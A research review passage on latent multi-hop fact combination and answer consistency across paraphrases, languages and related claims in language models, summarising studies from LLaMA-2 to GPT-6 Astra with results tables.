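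In *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024) looked for the two steps separately inside Meta's LLaMA-2 models. Meta trained all three sizes on the same amount of text, so they differ mainly in their number of parameters. The researchers used 45,595 prompts of 52 types, such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is".

The first test measures whether a model finds the bridge entity. It converts the model's internal state just after the words "the singer of 'Superstition'" into word probabilities, then checks whether "Stevie Wonder" is more probable than after a similar phrase that does not describe him, such as "the singer of 'Thriller'" (a different song) or "a plagiarist of 'Superstition'" (a different relation). The second test measures whether the model uses the bridge entity. It nudges the internal state in the direction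 that makes "Stevie Wonder" more probable. If the model uses him to answer, its prediction should then move closer to its prediction for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". Chance is 50% on each test, and the percentages below come from the best layer of each model.

| Parameters | Finds the bridge (different song) | Finds the bridge (different relation) | Uses the bridge | Prompt types with strong evidence of use |
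|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 71% | 63% | 64% | 10 of 52 |
| 13 billion | 72% | 64% | 65% | 7 of 52 |
| 70 billion | 78% | 76% | 61% | 5 of 52 |

The largest model was better at working out whom the prompt described, but no better at using that person to find the answer. This pattern is consistent with a model having the second fact but often storing it where the second step cannot reach it. The researchers suggested that this pattern might explain the flat gap in GPT-3. They also warned that they had examined one narrow route through the network, one layer at a time, and that a model could combine facts by other routes. The test also does not measure whether answers are correct.

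In more recent measurements, the gap narrows as models grow. Khandelwal and Pavlick gave models ten worked examples and then only an input, such as a book title, for which the model had to supply the author's birth year. They averaged results over four tasks with 100 questions each. The compositionality gap fell from 72% to 39% between the 1- and 405-billion-parameter Llama 3 models, and from 74% to 49% between the 1- and 32-billion-parameter versions of OLMo 2, an open model family. Each increase in size reduced the gap by less than the one before, and the instruction-tuned Llama 3 at 405 billion parameters did no better than Llama 3 at 70 billion.

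Only two of the four tasks combine facts about the world. The other two are translating a word's antonym into Spanish, and adding 100 to a number and then doubling it. The scoring also required an exact match, and a word can have several antonyms, so some answers marked wrong may be acceptable. The gap also depends heavily on the task, ranging from 20% to 100% for the 3-billion-parameter Llama model on a wider set of 18 tasks. These results show that the gap can fall with size, but they cannot show that extra parameters were responsible, because the developers did not hold the training text fixed across sizes.

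### How shortcuts inflate the scores

The gap can shrink even if models get no better at combining facts. Suppose a model has memorised the answers to 30% of the two-hop questions in a test and can combine the facts for 10% of the rest. It will answer 37% correctly. Now suppose a larger model, trained on more text, has memorised the answers to 50% but still combines the facts for 10% of the rest. It will answer 55% correctly, so its gap will be 18 points smaller.

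*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* tested leading models on two-hop questions from *Hopping Too Late*. The difference between answers with and without thinking seemed to shrink as models grew. The researchers had controlled for some shortcuts, but they could not rule out that larger models had seen more of the answers in their training data. They therefore used invented facts, but this can understate models' ability to combine facts, because models are unusually bad at combining facts learned through fine-tuning.

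Yang, Kassner and colleagues used real facts and removed questions that a model could have answered through a shortcut. They did this mainly by searching 4.8 billion documents for the first item and the answer together. If no document mentions both, the model probably had no chance to learn a direct association between them. They also dropped questions that gave part of the answer away, such as those where a person's surname suggests a country.

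The filter discards many fair questions, especially about famous people and places, because two names can appear in the same document without any statement that connects them. It can also miss a document that refers to one of the items by another name, and so keep a question it should discard. Most developers do not publish their training text, so the researchers had to search other collections, which may lack some of the documents a model was trained on.

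Yang, Kassner and colleagues tested 41 models on the remaining questions. When the bridge entity was a country, the best models correctly answered about 80% of the questions whose individual facts they knew. When it was a year, they answered about 5%. These results correspond to compositionality gaps of about 20% and 95%. Larger models did only slightly better than smaller ones. The models did far better when they could reason in writing, so the questions were not simply too obscure.

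The difference between countries and years is much larger than any effect of size in the study. One explanation comes from the theory that a model needs a second copy of a fact, stored in a higher layer, to use it as a second step. Ordinary text often describes a country without naming it and then says something about it, as in "the capital of the country where the treaty was signed". It seldom describes a year, such as "the year the singer was born", and then says who won a prize in that year. Models would therefore get much more practice at using facts about countries as a second step than facts about years. Nobody has tested this explanation directly on these models. If it is correct, a single overall score for combining facts depends mostly on which kinds of bridge a test contains.

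### Questions that no text is likely to answer

In January 2026 the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt published results on questions that join facts through arbitrary numbers. One asks who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year 1900 plus the atomic number of rubidium. The model has to recall the atomic number, add it to 1900, and recall the winner for that year. It is very unlikely that anyone has written a text that connects the two facts, so the test does not require a search of the training text. Greenblatt also chose types of question with many possible answers, so that always giving the most common answer would score under 5%.

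Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, answered 99.7% of the single questions correctly. With thinking, it also answered 96.8% of the combined questions. Direct answers were much worse:

| Model | Two hops, best setting | Two hops, no padding | Three hops, best setting | Three hops, no padding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | – | 3.9% | – |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 17% | 7% | 5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 46% | 34% | 18% |

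All the models that Greenblatt tested scored at or near chance on questions with four hops.

The best settings add padding between the question and the answer. Padding is text with no useful content, such as the numbers from 1 to 300. *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* reports that padding did not help models released before 2024 but helps many recent ones. Padding raised Opus 4.5's accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems from 45% to 51%. Repeating the question several times has a similar effect.

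Padding, such as counting to 300, gives a model more tokens at which to work in parallel, but no more layers. Later tokens can use a result from a high layer only in still higher layers, so padding cannot lengthen the chain of lookups that the model can perform. It does give the model more chances to complete the first lookup early enough for the second. The 14-point gain for both Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Pro suggests that many failures happen because a lookup is unreliable or late, rather than because two lookups in a row exceed what the network can do.

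These scores may also be inflated because Gemini 3 Pro has no setting that turns thinking off. Greenblatt tried to prevent reasoning by writing the start of the model's answer himself, and he counted any response that contained reasoning as wrong. Some reasoning might still have taken place without appearing in the output, but he put the chance that this greatly inflated the scores at a little under 10%. The near-chance results on four-hop questions support his estimate, because hidden reasoning would probably have let the model solve some of those questions.

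Scores also depend on which facts the questions use. When Greenblatt restricted the two-hop questions to facts that he thought were better known, Opus 4's score rose from 31% to 52%, but Gemini 3 Pro's fell from 60% to 53%. He suspected that Gemini was unusually good at remembering award winners, who appear less often in the restricted set. Newer models did not always score higher, since Opus 4 outscored its successor, Opus 4.5. Opus 4.5 is cheaper to use, so it may be smaller, but Anthropic has not published the size of either model.

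In a related experiment, Greenblatt asked models to add two recalled numbers, such as the atomic number of one element and the age at which someone died. A model can look up both numbers at the same time, and Opus 4.5 got 85.7% of these sums right and Gemini 3 Pro 89.0%. When he asked for the name of the element whose atomic number equals such a sum, scores fell to 7.3% for Opus 4.5 and 36.0% for Gemini 3 Pro. The two sets of questions are not perfectly matched, because the harder one leaves out atomic numbers as starting facts. But these models can easily name an element when the question states its atomic number. They struggled when they had to work out the number internally and then use it to look something up, which is the same step that did not improve with size in LLaMA-2.

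The results also suggest a limit on how many hops a model can complete. Gemini 3 Pro's score fell from 60% on two hops to 34% on three, as if the extra hop succeeded a little over half the time. At that rate it would have scored about 19% on four hops, but it scored at or near chance.

### When models can think

Thinking removes most of this difficulty. With thinking, Opus 4.5 scored above 95% at every number of hops, including the four-hop questions that no model could answer directly.

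Khandelwal and Pavlick found a smaller benefit from reasoning. The gap was 41% for DeepSeek-V3 and 31% for DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model of the same generation, and 49% for GPT-4o and 18% for o4-mini. They gave the reasoning models up to 2,000 tokens to think. Part of the remaining gap may come from their tasks and strict marking, since a model that gives a different antonym from the one in the answer key is marked wrong.

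Models can also improve at different speeds with and without written reasoning. Ward, Gould and Woodruff, in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, gave 43 sets of tasks of many kinds to 14 models from GPT-2 to GPT-5.5 and prevented the models from reasoning in writing. For each model, they measured how long a person would take to do the tasks that the model completed with 50% success. That length doubled about once a year and reached about three minutes for GPT-5.5. When models can reason in writing, the equivalent figure for software tasks has doubled about twice as fast. The two trends separated after GPT-4, and Ward and colleagues conclude that most gains since then have come from written reasoning. This implies that a model's success on two-hop questions with written reasoning is weak evidence of how well its stored facts connect without it.

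### Facts stated in the prompt

Even when the prompt stated both facts, so that the models did not have to retrieve them, the largest models in Allen-Zhu's *Part 4.2* answered the question about birth years correctly only about half the time, where guessing gives a third. The models could read the prompt, since every one of them named the right year at least 99% of the time when it simply listed five people and their birth years. The conclusion held when the test used cities, colleges or full dates instead of years, and when the wording changed. Allen-Zhu recommends adding simple two-hop examples to the training text from an early stage, because a trillion tokens of filtered web text had barely begun to teach the skill.

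Released models do much better. Greenblatt gave Opus 4.5 a table for each step of a question, such as a list of physics laureates by year. When he repeated the question and the tables, the model correctly answered all two- and three-hop questions and more than 75% of four-hop ones. He notes that this is a simple matching task that requires no knowledge. In *ImplicitHop*, three large open models (DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron) answered every two-hop question correctly when the prompt contained the facts under invented names. Kimi correctly answered 99% of three-hop questions, 81% of four-hop ones and 58% of five-hop ones.

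Nobody has separated the effect of scale on this difference from the effects of instruction tuning and reasoning practice, which Allen-Zhu deliberately left out of training. Greenblatt also repeated the question, which would have helped the models.

*ImplicitHop* also tested facts the models had to recall. Its chains came from 30 kinds of relation in Wikidata, a public database of facts, and a chain was used only if the model answered each of its single-hop questions correctly. Chains whose non-neighboring items had a direct link in Wikidata were also dropped, which is a weaker safeguard than a search through billions of documents. The same three models answered only 37% to 64% of the two-hop questions, and at most 12% of those with four or more hops.

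These models can therefore perform two steps in a row, so the problem must lie in how they store or retrieve the facts. Attention can access a fact in the prompt in most layers, but a model may be able to retrieve a stored fact only in certain layers.

A third condition in the same study stated the facts in the prompt under their real names, so that models could use both the prompt and their memory. Accuracy on six-hop questions was 36% to 71%, compared with 4% to 29% when the models had only the prompt and 2% to 6% when they had only memory. The lowest score with both sources was higher than the sum of the best scores with each source alone. Stored knowledge seems to help considerably in following a chain of facts that the model can also read, even if it is of little use by itself on six-hop questions. However, real names may also make it easier to rule out the wrong chains in the prompt.

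### Better knowledge or better combining

GPT-4 answered 9.7% of Greenblatt's two-hop questions and Gemini 3 Pro answered 60%. Some of that improvement must come from knowing more single facts. Greenblatt reports accuracy on single-fact questions only for Opus 4.5, so how much has to be estimated.

If we ignore guesses and assume that Gemini 3 Pro knew all the facts, it combined them 60% of the time. If GPT-4 had combined facts equally well, its score of 9.7% would mean that it knew both facts for only about 16% of the questions. It would then have known roughly 40% of the single facts, assuming that knowing one fact was independent of knowing the other. This is implausibly low for atomic numbers, the ages at which famous people died, Nobel laureates and the order in which American states joined the union.

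Suppose instead that GPT-4 knew both facts for 70% of the questions. It then combined them about 14% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro did so about 4.3 times as often, and its better knowledge multiplied the score by a further 1.4 or so. The 70% is a guess, but better combining would be the larger factor with any reasonable figure. Some of the gain in combining comes from padding, which GPT-4 could not use. Without padding, Gemini scored 46%, still more than three times what GPT-4 would have scored with the same knowledge.

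Most of Greenblatt's questions have a number or year as the intermediate answer. In the earlier study by Yang, Kassner and colleagues, the best models succeeded on questions of this kind only about 5% of the time. GPT-4 scores close to that on Greenblatt's questions, and later models score far higher. The comparison is rough because the studies use different questions and only the earlier one restricts the score to facts the model knows. But it suggests that the earlier study's finding that scale helps only slightly no longer holds for the best models.

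These results don't isolate the effect of scale, because OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have not published the sizes of these models. The sizes of the Llama 3 models are public, but their results are weaker, since the gap stopped narrowing at 70 billion parameters.

Knowing facts and combining them are also hard to separate. A model may be able to state a fact when asked directly but retrieve it too weakly or too late to use it as a step toward another answer. If so, repeated exposure to a fact would improve combining even after the model can answer a question about that fact alone. Opus 4's higher score on better-known facts is consistent with this, although the model may also have known more of them. Dividing the gain strictly into knowledge and combining would miss such cases, because the usual tests count a fact as known once the model can answer a question about it.

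### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in 2026, is much better than earlier models at answering directly. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon* reports results from September on 37 of Ward and colleagues' task sets. On a test of chained lookups, GPT-5.5 scored 63% and Astra scored 100%, with no errors on chains of up to ten steps. On two sets of school exam questions, which depend more on knowledge, Astra made roughly 30% and 40% fewer errors than GPT-5.5. Astra therefore seems to have improved more at chaining steps than at knowing facts.

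Astra answered so many of the tasks correctly that the researchers could not estimate its limit properly. They added ten imaginary sets of longer tasks, assumed Astra would fail all of them, and estimated the limit at between eight minutes and an hour of human work. A reader objected that there was no good reason to assume complete failure. Ward and colleagues' trend had predicted about seven minutes by 2028, so even the low end exceeds that prediction.

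Subramani tested models on real facts, also in September. He wrote 24 questions himself, so the exact questions could not have been in the training text. He asked Astra and an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, each question at least 20 times. OpenAI's system reported no reasoning tokens in any of the answers. Astra never did worse than Sol. Four of the questions start from a city whose airport is named after an inventor. The model has to count the letters in the inventor's surname and name the element with that atomic number. The questions differ in how they identify the city.

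| How the question identifies the city | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| By name (Belgrade) | 100% | 30% |
| As the national capital farthest down the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| The same, but on the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| The same, but on the longest river through Einstein's birthplace | 20% | 0% |

Each row adds a step, and Astra's accuracy falls each time. Subramani estimates that Astra can handle four or five hops, even when one of the facts is fairly rare, and that Sol can handle two or three. The scores come from asking one question many times, so they measure how reliably a model answers that question, not how often it would answer similar questions correctly. Surnames rarely have more than a dozen letters, so there are only about ten plausible answers, and a score of 20% may be little better than guessing. A model could also skip a step, for example by associating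 Ulm directly with the Danube, though Subramani thinks this is unlikely for most of the questions.

He suspects that the cause is a looped design, in which the model passes information through the same layers more than once, because this would give it another chance to look up a fact in an early layer after it has found the bridge entity. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments on invented facts, a looped model combined facts that a standard one could not. According to Subramani, OpenAI attributes the improvement to Astra's greater intelligence, not to looping. The evidence for the design comes from press reports, and Raschka warns that the reporter may have misunderstood the technique. He adds that extra passes through the layers increase the computation a model does before each word, much as making the model larger would.

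If Subramani is right, the largest recent gain in combining facts came from a change that lets a model use one store of facts several times, rather than from more parameters or more text. The gain may instead be the clearest sign so far that direct combining improves with general capability, if OpenAI is right. Astra still fails some questions that Subramani thinks a person who knew the facts could answer in under two minutes.

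## Tests of released models: consistency across wordings, languages and related claims

A reworded question should be easier for a model than a reversed or two-hop one, because the answer stays the same. A model with integrated access to its facts would name the same city whether asked where the painter Anne Redpath "passed away" or where her life "ended". In practice, a model may answer Edinburgh to one and London to the other.

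The Redpath example comes from ParaRel, a test that Elazar, Kassner and colleagues introduced in 2021. They took facts from Wikidata and wrote several fill-in-the-blank sentences for each relation. ParaRel scores paraphrase consistency as the share of sentence pairs to which the model gives the same answer, whether or not that answer is right. A model that answers Edinburgh, London and Edinburgh to three wordings gives the same answer for one pair out of three, so it scores 33%. The model chooses from a fixed list of answers for each relation, and the score covers only relations with a single correct answer.

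In *The Effect of Scaling, Retrieval Augmentation and Form on the Factual Consistency* (2023), Hagström, Saynova and colleagues removed duplicate and contradictory entries from ParaRel and tested Meta's LLaMA models on it. They also tested Atlas, a much smaller model that retrieves 20 Wikipedia passages before it answers.

| Model | Parameters | Consistency | Accuracy, one wording | Correct in every wording |
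|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 7 billion | 67% | 67% | 36% |
| LLaMA | 13 billion | 68% | 70% | 39% |
| LLaMA | 33 billion | 70% | 75% | 42% |
| LLaMA | 65 billion | 71% | 75% | 43% |
| Atlas, no retrieval | 330 million | 60% | 41% | 24% |
| Atlas, with retrieval | 330 million | 74% | 80% | 42% |

Consistency rose by about one percentage point each time LLaMA doubled in size, which Hagström and colleagues describe as diminishing returns. At that rate, a LLaMA model would need about 33 trillion parameters to reach 80% consistency. Four models can't support such a long extrapolation, but it shows how slow the trend was.

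Atlas, with about 200 times fewer parameters, was slightly more consistent than the largest LLaMA model. Its consistency fell to 60% without the retrieved passages, so its advantage came from them. Retrieval is therefore a practical way to make answers more consistent, but the improvement is not evidence that the knowledge in a model's weights has become more integrated.

Some of the inconsistency also came from the test itself. A few templates produce awkward sentences, such as "Solar Mass is named after Sun", and some lists contain overlapping answers, such as Glasgow and Scotland for a birthplace. A model that gives both loses points even if both are true.

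### Consistency rises with accuracy

The more accurate LLaMA models were also more consistent, and part of that link is arithmetic. Srikanth, Carpuat and Rudinger (2024), in *How often are errors in natural language reasoning due to paraphrastic variability?*, define consistency as the chance that a model gets two wordings of a question both right or both wrong. If θ is the share of a question's wordings that the model answers correctly, then

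consistency = the average over all questions of θ² + (1 − θ)²

A model that is right 80% of the time can have a consistency anywhere from 68% to 100%. It is 100% if the model answers four fifths of the questions correctly in every wording and the rest in none. It is 68% if the model answers every question correctly in 80% of wordings, because two wordings of a question are then both answered correctly 64% of the time and both incorrectly 4% of the time. At 95% accuracy the minimum is 90.5%, so a very accurate model will look consistent even if all of its errors depend on wording.

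To allow for this, Srikanth and colleagues calculate how much of the variation in a model's correctness is due to wording. If that share is *s* and the accuracy is *A*, their formulas give

consistency = 1 − 2*s* × *A*(1 − *A*)

If *s* stays at 40%, raising accuracy from 60% to 90% raises consistency from 81% to 93%, even though wording matters as much as before relative to other sources of error.

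They used this measure to test the effect of more training text, comparing five versions of RoBERTa, a model that predicts hidden words, trained on between 1 million and about 30 billion tokens. All had 125 million parameters except the first, which had 45 million. After identical fine-tuning, each model had to judge whether a new sentence made a conclusion more or less likely. For example, "The bowling ball falls in the gutter first" makes it less likely that a woman is getting a strike.

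Consistency rose with every increase in training text, and it rose fastest up to 100 million tokens. Beyond that, it rose only about as much as the gain in accuracy implied, and *s* stayed roughly constant. Similarly, in the reversal results for Gemma 3, larger models made fewer errors of both kinds, but the ratio between the two hardly changed. However, this study tested everyday inference rather than recall of facts, and its models are very small by current standards.

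### Level averages and changing answers

Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models in *Same Question, Different Answers*, the fullest recent study of consistency across wordings. They used two sets of factual questions, SimpleQA and TruthfulQA, and two sets of mathematics problems, GSM8K and MATH. TruthfulQA's questions invite common misconceptions, and GSM8K contains school word problems.

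OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini reworded each question several times, changing its structure or tone. The researchers dropped any version that shared at least 80% of its words with the original, and any version that either GPT-4.1-mini or a separate model judged to differ in meaning. Human annotators who checked about 1,250 pairs agreed with this procedure 92% to 98% of the time, depending on the question set. The tested models answered without random sampling, so chance variation between attempts cannot explain why their answers changed.

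Average accuracy across the rewordings was usually within 5 points of accuracy on the original questions. Individual answers were much less stable. GPT-4.1 had almost the same accuracy on SimpleQA before and after rewording, but the published percentages imply that many of its answers changed:

| | Correct after rewording | Not correct after rewording | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct in the original wording | 353 | 45 | 398 |
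| Not correct in the original wording | 46 | 596 | 642 |
| Total | 399 | 641 | 1,040 |

GPT-4.1 answered 398 questions correctly in the original wording and 399 after rewording, where each question was scored by the result the model produced most often across the new versions. Although the totals were almost equal, 45 questions changed from correct to not correct and 46 changed the other way. The 46 gains count against the idea that the model had simply memorised the benchmark's wording, since that would produce mostly losses.

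The most common result differed from the original one for up to 23% of questions. Graders labelled answers on the factual sets as correct, incorrect or not attempted, so a change there does not always involve a correct answer. For Qwen3 with 1.7 billion parameters, the label changed on 89 of 385 TruthfulQA questions (23%), but only 44 of those changes involved a correct answer. In the other 45, the model switched between answering wrongly and declining to answer. On MATH, where an answer is either right or wrong, the smallest Qwen3 model switched between right and wrong on 23% of problems.

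Faghih and colleagues also report that up to almost 48% of question sets contained at least two different labels. This figure depends heavily on the number of wordings, and each GSM8K problem had about eight rewordings. If every wording had an independent 5% chance of receiving an odd label, 37% of sets of nine would contain a conflict. Two randomly chosen wordings of the same factual question received different labels at most 23% of the time.

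### Why WikiProfile found no effect of wording

Calderon and colleagues found no significant effect of wording in WikiProfile, their test of Wikipedia facts. They ran 104 statistical tests, covering 13 models, with and without thinking, and four pairs of question types. Each test compared a model's success rates on questions that closely followed Wikipedia's wording and on more natural versions.

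The GPT-4.1 example shows how both studies can be right. The WikiProfile tests would compare the two totals, 398 and 399, and correctly find no difference, but they were not designed to detect the 91 questions on which the result changed. WikiProfile's finding means that neither style of question was harder on average, while Faghih and colleagues found that rewording changes which questions a model gets right.

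The studies also differ in ways that probably affect how often answers change. Calderon and colleagues scored each question on eight sampled answers, while Faghih and colleagues used one answer per wording. SimpleQA is also harder for GPT-4.1 than WikiProfile. The model answered only 38% of SimpleQA questions correctly, but it recalled 86% of its encoded WikiProfile facts in response to forward questions. Answers are more likely to change when a model has only partly learned the fact. GPT-4.1 lost about 6% of its correct answers after rewording on TruthfulQA, where it scored 76%, compared with 11% on SimpleQA.

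Calderon and colleagues' strict rule for knowing a fact takes changes in wording into account. GPT-4.1's SimpleQA results show the effect of such a rule. The model answered 38% of questions correctly in the original wording but only 25% correctly in every wording, so about a third of its correct answers depended on how the question was phrased.

### Consistency without knowledge

Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters changed its answers least on SimpleQA, on 1.8% of questions, but it was correct on only 0.4% because it declined to answer 97% of the time. GPT-4.1 changed its answers on 13.9% of questions but answered far more questions correctly.

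A model can also look consistent because it gives the same answer to every question, right or wrong. If it answered "London" whenever it was asked where someone died, rewording the question would make no difference. When Srikanth and colleagues fine-tuned models on 5% or less of their training examples, the models gave one answer to everything, so they were highly consistent but right only about half the time on a two-way choice. With more examples, the models became more accurate and less consistent because they had started to distinguish between questions.

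Consistency therefore means little unless researchers also report accuracy. Researchers can instead measure the share of a model's originally correct answers that it loses when questions are reworded. Like the compositionality gap, this measure excludes questions the model originally got wrong. Qwen2.5 lost two of its five correct answers on SimpleQA (40%), and GPT-4.1 lost 11%.

### Size and thinking in the Qwen3 family

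Faghih and colleagues tested six sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3, with and without thinking. The first two columns of figures below are for direct answers to TruthfulQA, and the others show how often the result changed after rewording.

| Parameters | Accuracy | Correct answers lost | TruthfulQA changes, direct | TruthfulQA changes, thinking | SimpleQA changes, direct | SimpleQA changes, thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
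| 0.6 billion | 20.4% | 27.1% | 21.9% | 20.0% | 9.1% | 28.4% |
| 1.7 billion | 16.9% | 33.8% | 23.1% | 17.7% | 21.8% | 13.7% |
| 4 billion | 35.7% | 14.6% | 19.0% | 10.9% | 20.3% | 18.8% |
| 8 billion | 47.4% | 9.4% | 15.7% | 8.0% | 16.3% | 20.2% |
| 14 billion | 62.6% | 7.8% | 11.7% | 9.9% | 16.3% | 19.2% |
| 32 billion | 65.2% | 10.7% | 13.7% | 9.5% | 15.0% | 20.5% |

On TruthfulQA, the two smallest models lost about 30% of their correct answers and the three largest about 9%. Most of the improvement had occurred by 8 billion parameters. A comparison on questions that every size initially answered correctly might show a larger gain. The pattern was similar in mathematics, where changes on GSM8K fell from 17.7% for the smallest model to 4.1% for the largest.

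Averaged over the four sets of questions, thinking made the models more accurate and more consistent. On SimpleQA, however, it increased the number of changes in the three largest models, which got only 2% to 5% of the questions right in either mode. In the 32-billion-parameter model, only about 2% of questions changed between correct and not correct, with or without thinking. Nearly all the extra changes were between wrong answers and refusals to answer. Thinking seems to have made the model less consistent about whether to attempt a question, and it could not supply facts that the model lacked. The results for the two modes also cover somewhat different questions, because the researchers kept only results on which their graders agreed.

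When SimpleQA questions were reworded, GPT-4o lost 32% of its correct answers and GPT-4.1-mini lost 17%, although GPT-4o answered more questions correctly. GPT-4o declined to answer more than half of the questions and GPT-4.1-mini declined 4%, so some of GPT-4o's losses were probably refusals. How readily a model answers depends on post-training, so consistency on these questions is not a reliable measure of the effects of scale.

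Errors in the rewordings affect the results more for strong models than for weak ones. When Faghih and colleagues also required GPT-5 to confirm that the meaning was unchanged, GPT-4.1's rate of changed answers on GSM8K fell from 3.1% to 2.0%, while the smallest Qwen3 model's stayed at about 18%. Stricter checking therefore increases the measured advantage of stronger models. However, Srikanth and colleagues found that models were less consistent on human rewordings than on machine-written ones in three of their four data sets, so real users may see more inconsistency than Faghih and colleagues measured.

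Faghih and colleagues treat a correct answer to any one wording of a question as a sign that the model knows the fact. To bring out such knowledge, they had models rephrase a SimpleQA question several times before answering it. Six of seven models gave more correct answers, but some also guessed much more often. GPT-3.5's correct answers rose from 9% to 12%, while its wrong answers rose from 40% to 68%. The result for GPT-4.1 is better evidence of hidden knowledge, because its correct answers rose by 2.4 percentage points and its wrong answers hardly changed.

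### Rewordings designed to cause errors

Ordinary rewordings may miss the cases in which a model is weakest. In *Hallucination-R1*, Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to reword questions so that they keep their meaning but Qwen2.5-3B answers them wrongly. They then tested the rewordings on other models, using only questions that each model had first answered correctly. The table shows how often the models then answered wrongly.

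| Model | SimpleQuestions, one rewording | PopQA, one rewording | TruthfulQA, one rewording | SimpleQuestions, at least one of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 40.1% | 37.6% | 48.0% | 86.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 36.8% | 37.3% | 45.5% | 73.7% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 34.6% | 38.1% | 48.4% | 71.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 39.8% | 46.3% | 41.7% | 51.4% |
| GPT-5 | 9.9% | 8.3% | 6.2% | 26.0% |

A tenfold increase in the size of Qwen2.5 made almost no difference on TruthfulQA or on PopQA, a set of short factual questions. DeepSeek-V3, which is much larger still, did no better than the smallest Qwen model on single rewordings of SimpleQuestions, another set of short factual questions, and did worse on PopQA. GPT-5 made far fewer errors, although it had answered two to six times as many questions correctly in the first place. Thinking is unlikely to be the whole reason for GPT-5's fewer errors, because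 the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 performed much like DeepSeek-V3.

The last column shows that DeepSeek-V3's errors were concentrated on particular questions, which a single error rate would not reveal. If each of five rewordings had an independent 39.8% chance of causing an error, at least one would do so for 92% of questions. The figure for Qwen2.5-3B, 86.7%, is close to that, so almost any fact it knew could fail under some wording. DeepSeek-V3's figure is only 51.4%, so about half of its known facts survived all five rewordings.

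The trend also depends on how difficult the rewordings are. When Yu and colleagues used a smaller rewriting model, Qwen2.5's error rate on single rewordings of SimpleQuestions fell from 30% at 3 billion parameters to 23% at 32 billion. Another language model judged whether the meaning had stayed the same, so some errors may come from rewordings that changed the question's meaning.

### The same fact in different languages

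Translating a question changes every word but keeps the meaning, so it is a more demanding test than paraphrasing. *On the Entity-Level Alignment in Crosslingual Consistency* (2025) reports that agreement between answers in different languages rose from 35% in the 1-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma to 64% in the 12-billion-parameter version.

The 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model had encoded more than four times as many WikiProfile facts as the 1-billion-parameter one. Some of that rise must come from this difference, since a model guessing in both languages will often give different answers. The larger model was also trained on more text.

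The study also separates recognising names from recalling facts. Nearly all the models could match the names of people, places and things across languages, often for more than 95% of facts, but they still often gave different answers about those facts. When a model failed to match the names, its answers agreed less than 10% of the time, whatever its size. Matching names therefore seems necessary but not sufficient for consistent answers, and larger models improved mostly at connecting a name to the right fact.

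Ai, Ihsani and Kan (2025), in *Are Knowledge and Reference in Multilingual Language Models Cross-Lingually Consistent?*, found that agreement also depends on the languages' family and script. Of the remedies they tested, the most promising were training on text that mixes languages and training models to match words across languages.

von Rad, Arts and colleagues (2026), in *PolyFact*, compared training methods on 60,000 facts, each stated in 12 languages. Ordinary fine-tuning on the correct answers gave the highest accuracy on questions like those in training, but it did not give the highest consistency. The method that raised consistency most did not carry over to answers in free text. A form of reinforcement learning that pools rewards across languages transferred best to free-text answers and to languages absent from training, at least for a model that was already multilingual. Further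 pretraining helped models trained mainly in one language a little and harmed multilingual ones. Accuracy and agreement across languages can therefore move separately even when a model's size stays the same. Whether a model uses the same internal features in each language is a separate question, which requires looking inside it.

### Negation, entailment and probability

A model might answer every version of a question the same way and still give contradictory answers to related questions. Someone who is 80% sure that Oasis formed in Manchester should be 20% sure that they did not, and at least 80% sure that they formed in England. New evidence should change these figures by the amount probability theory requires.

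It is not obvious how to find such degrees of belief, or credences, in a language model. As *Are language models rational?* (2024) points out, a model's probabilities concern the next token, while a credence concerns a whole claim. *How to quantify the coherence of a set of beliefs* (2024) discusses a method that reads credences from a model's internal states. If *q* is the credence in a claim and *r* the credence in its negation, the method looks for a reading that makes

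(*q* + *r* − 1)² + min(*q*, *r*)²

as small as possible. Credences of 0.8 and 0.2 give 0.04, while the incoherent pair 0.8 and 0.6 gives 0.52. The second term discourages a reading that puts everything at 0.5, which would satisfy the first term perfectly. Because the method searches for a coherent reading, a low value does not establish that the model's answers are coherent.

*Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2025) cites two earlier studies in which larger models broke rules of logic and probability less often than smaller ones. The paper itself tests how models respond to evidence. Suppose a speaker is about to name a favorite author, and a model gives Shakespeare three times the probability of Jane Austen. The speaker then says, "I prefer reading social observers." If the model rates that remark four times as likely from an Austen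 fan as from a Shakespeare fan, Bayes' theorem requires the odds to move from 3:1 for Shakespeare to 4:3 for Austen.

The researchers tested each model on 6,460 combinations of evidence, context and pairs of options in ten categories. For each combination, they calculated the change in log odds that Bayes' theorem required, given the model's own probabilities, and the change that actually occurred. They measured coherence as the correlation between the two changes. The slope shows how far a model shifts for each unit of change that the theorem requires. Both would be 1 for a model that followed the theorem exactly.

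| Family | Parameters (billions) | Coherence | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.14 → 1.61 | 0.48 → 0.60 | 0.35 → 0.33 |
| Pythia | 0.21 → 12.0 | 0.51 → 0.68 | 0.34 → 0.40 |
| Llama 3 | 1.24 → 8.03 | 0.66 → 0.74 | 0.38 → 0.46 |
| Falcon 3 | 1.67 → 10.31 | 0.59 → 0.69 | 0.30 → 0.35 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 3.09 → 14.77 | 0.67 → 0.74 | 0.39 → 0.48 |

Across all the models, coherence rose steadily with the logarithm of the number of parameters (a correlation of 0.91). The Pythia models share the same training text, so their gain must come from the number of parameters. In four Pythia models followed through training, coherence rose slightly with more training steps, but the trend was not statistically significant. By contrast, Srikanth and colleagues found that more training text made models of a fixed size more consistent, though the two studies tested different skills.

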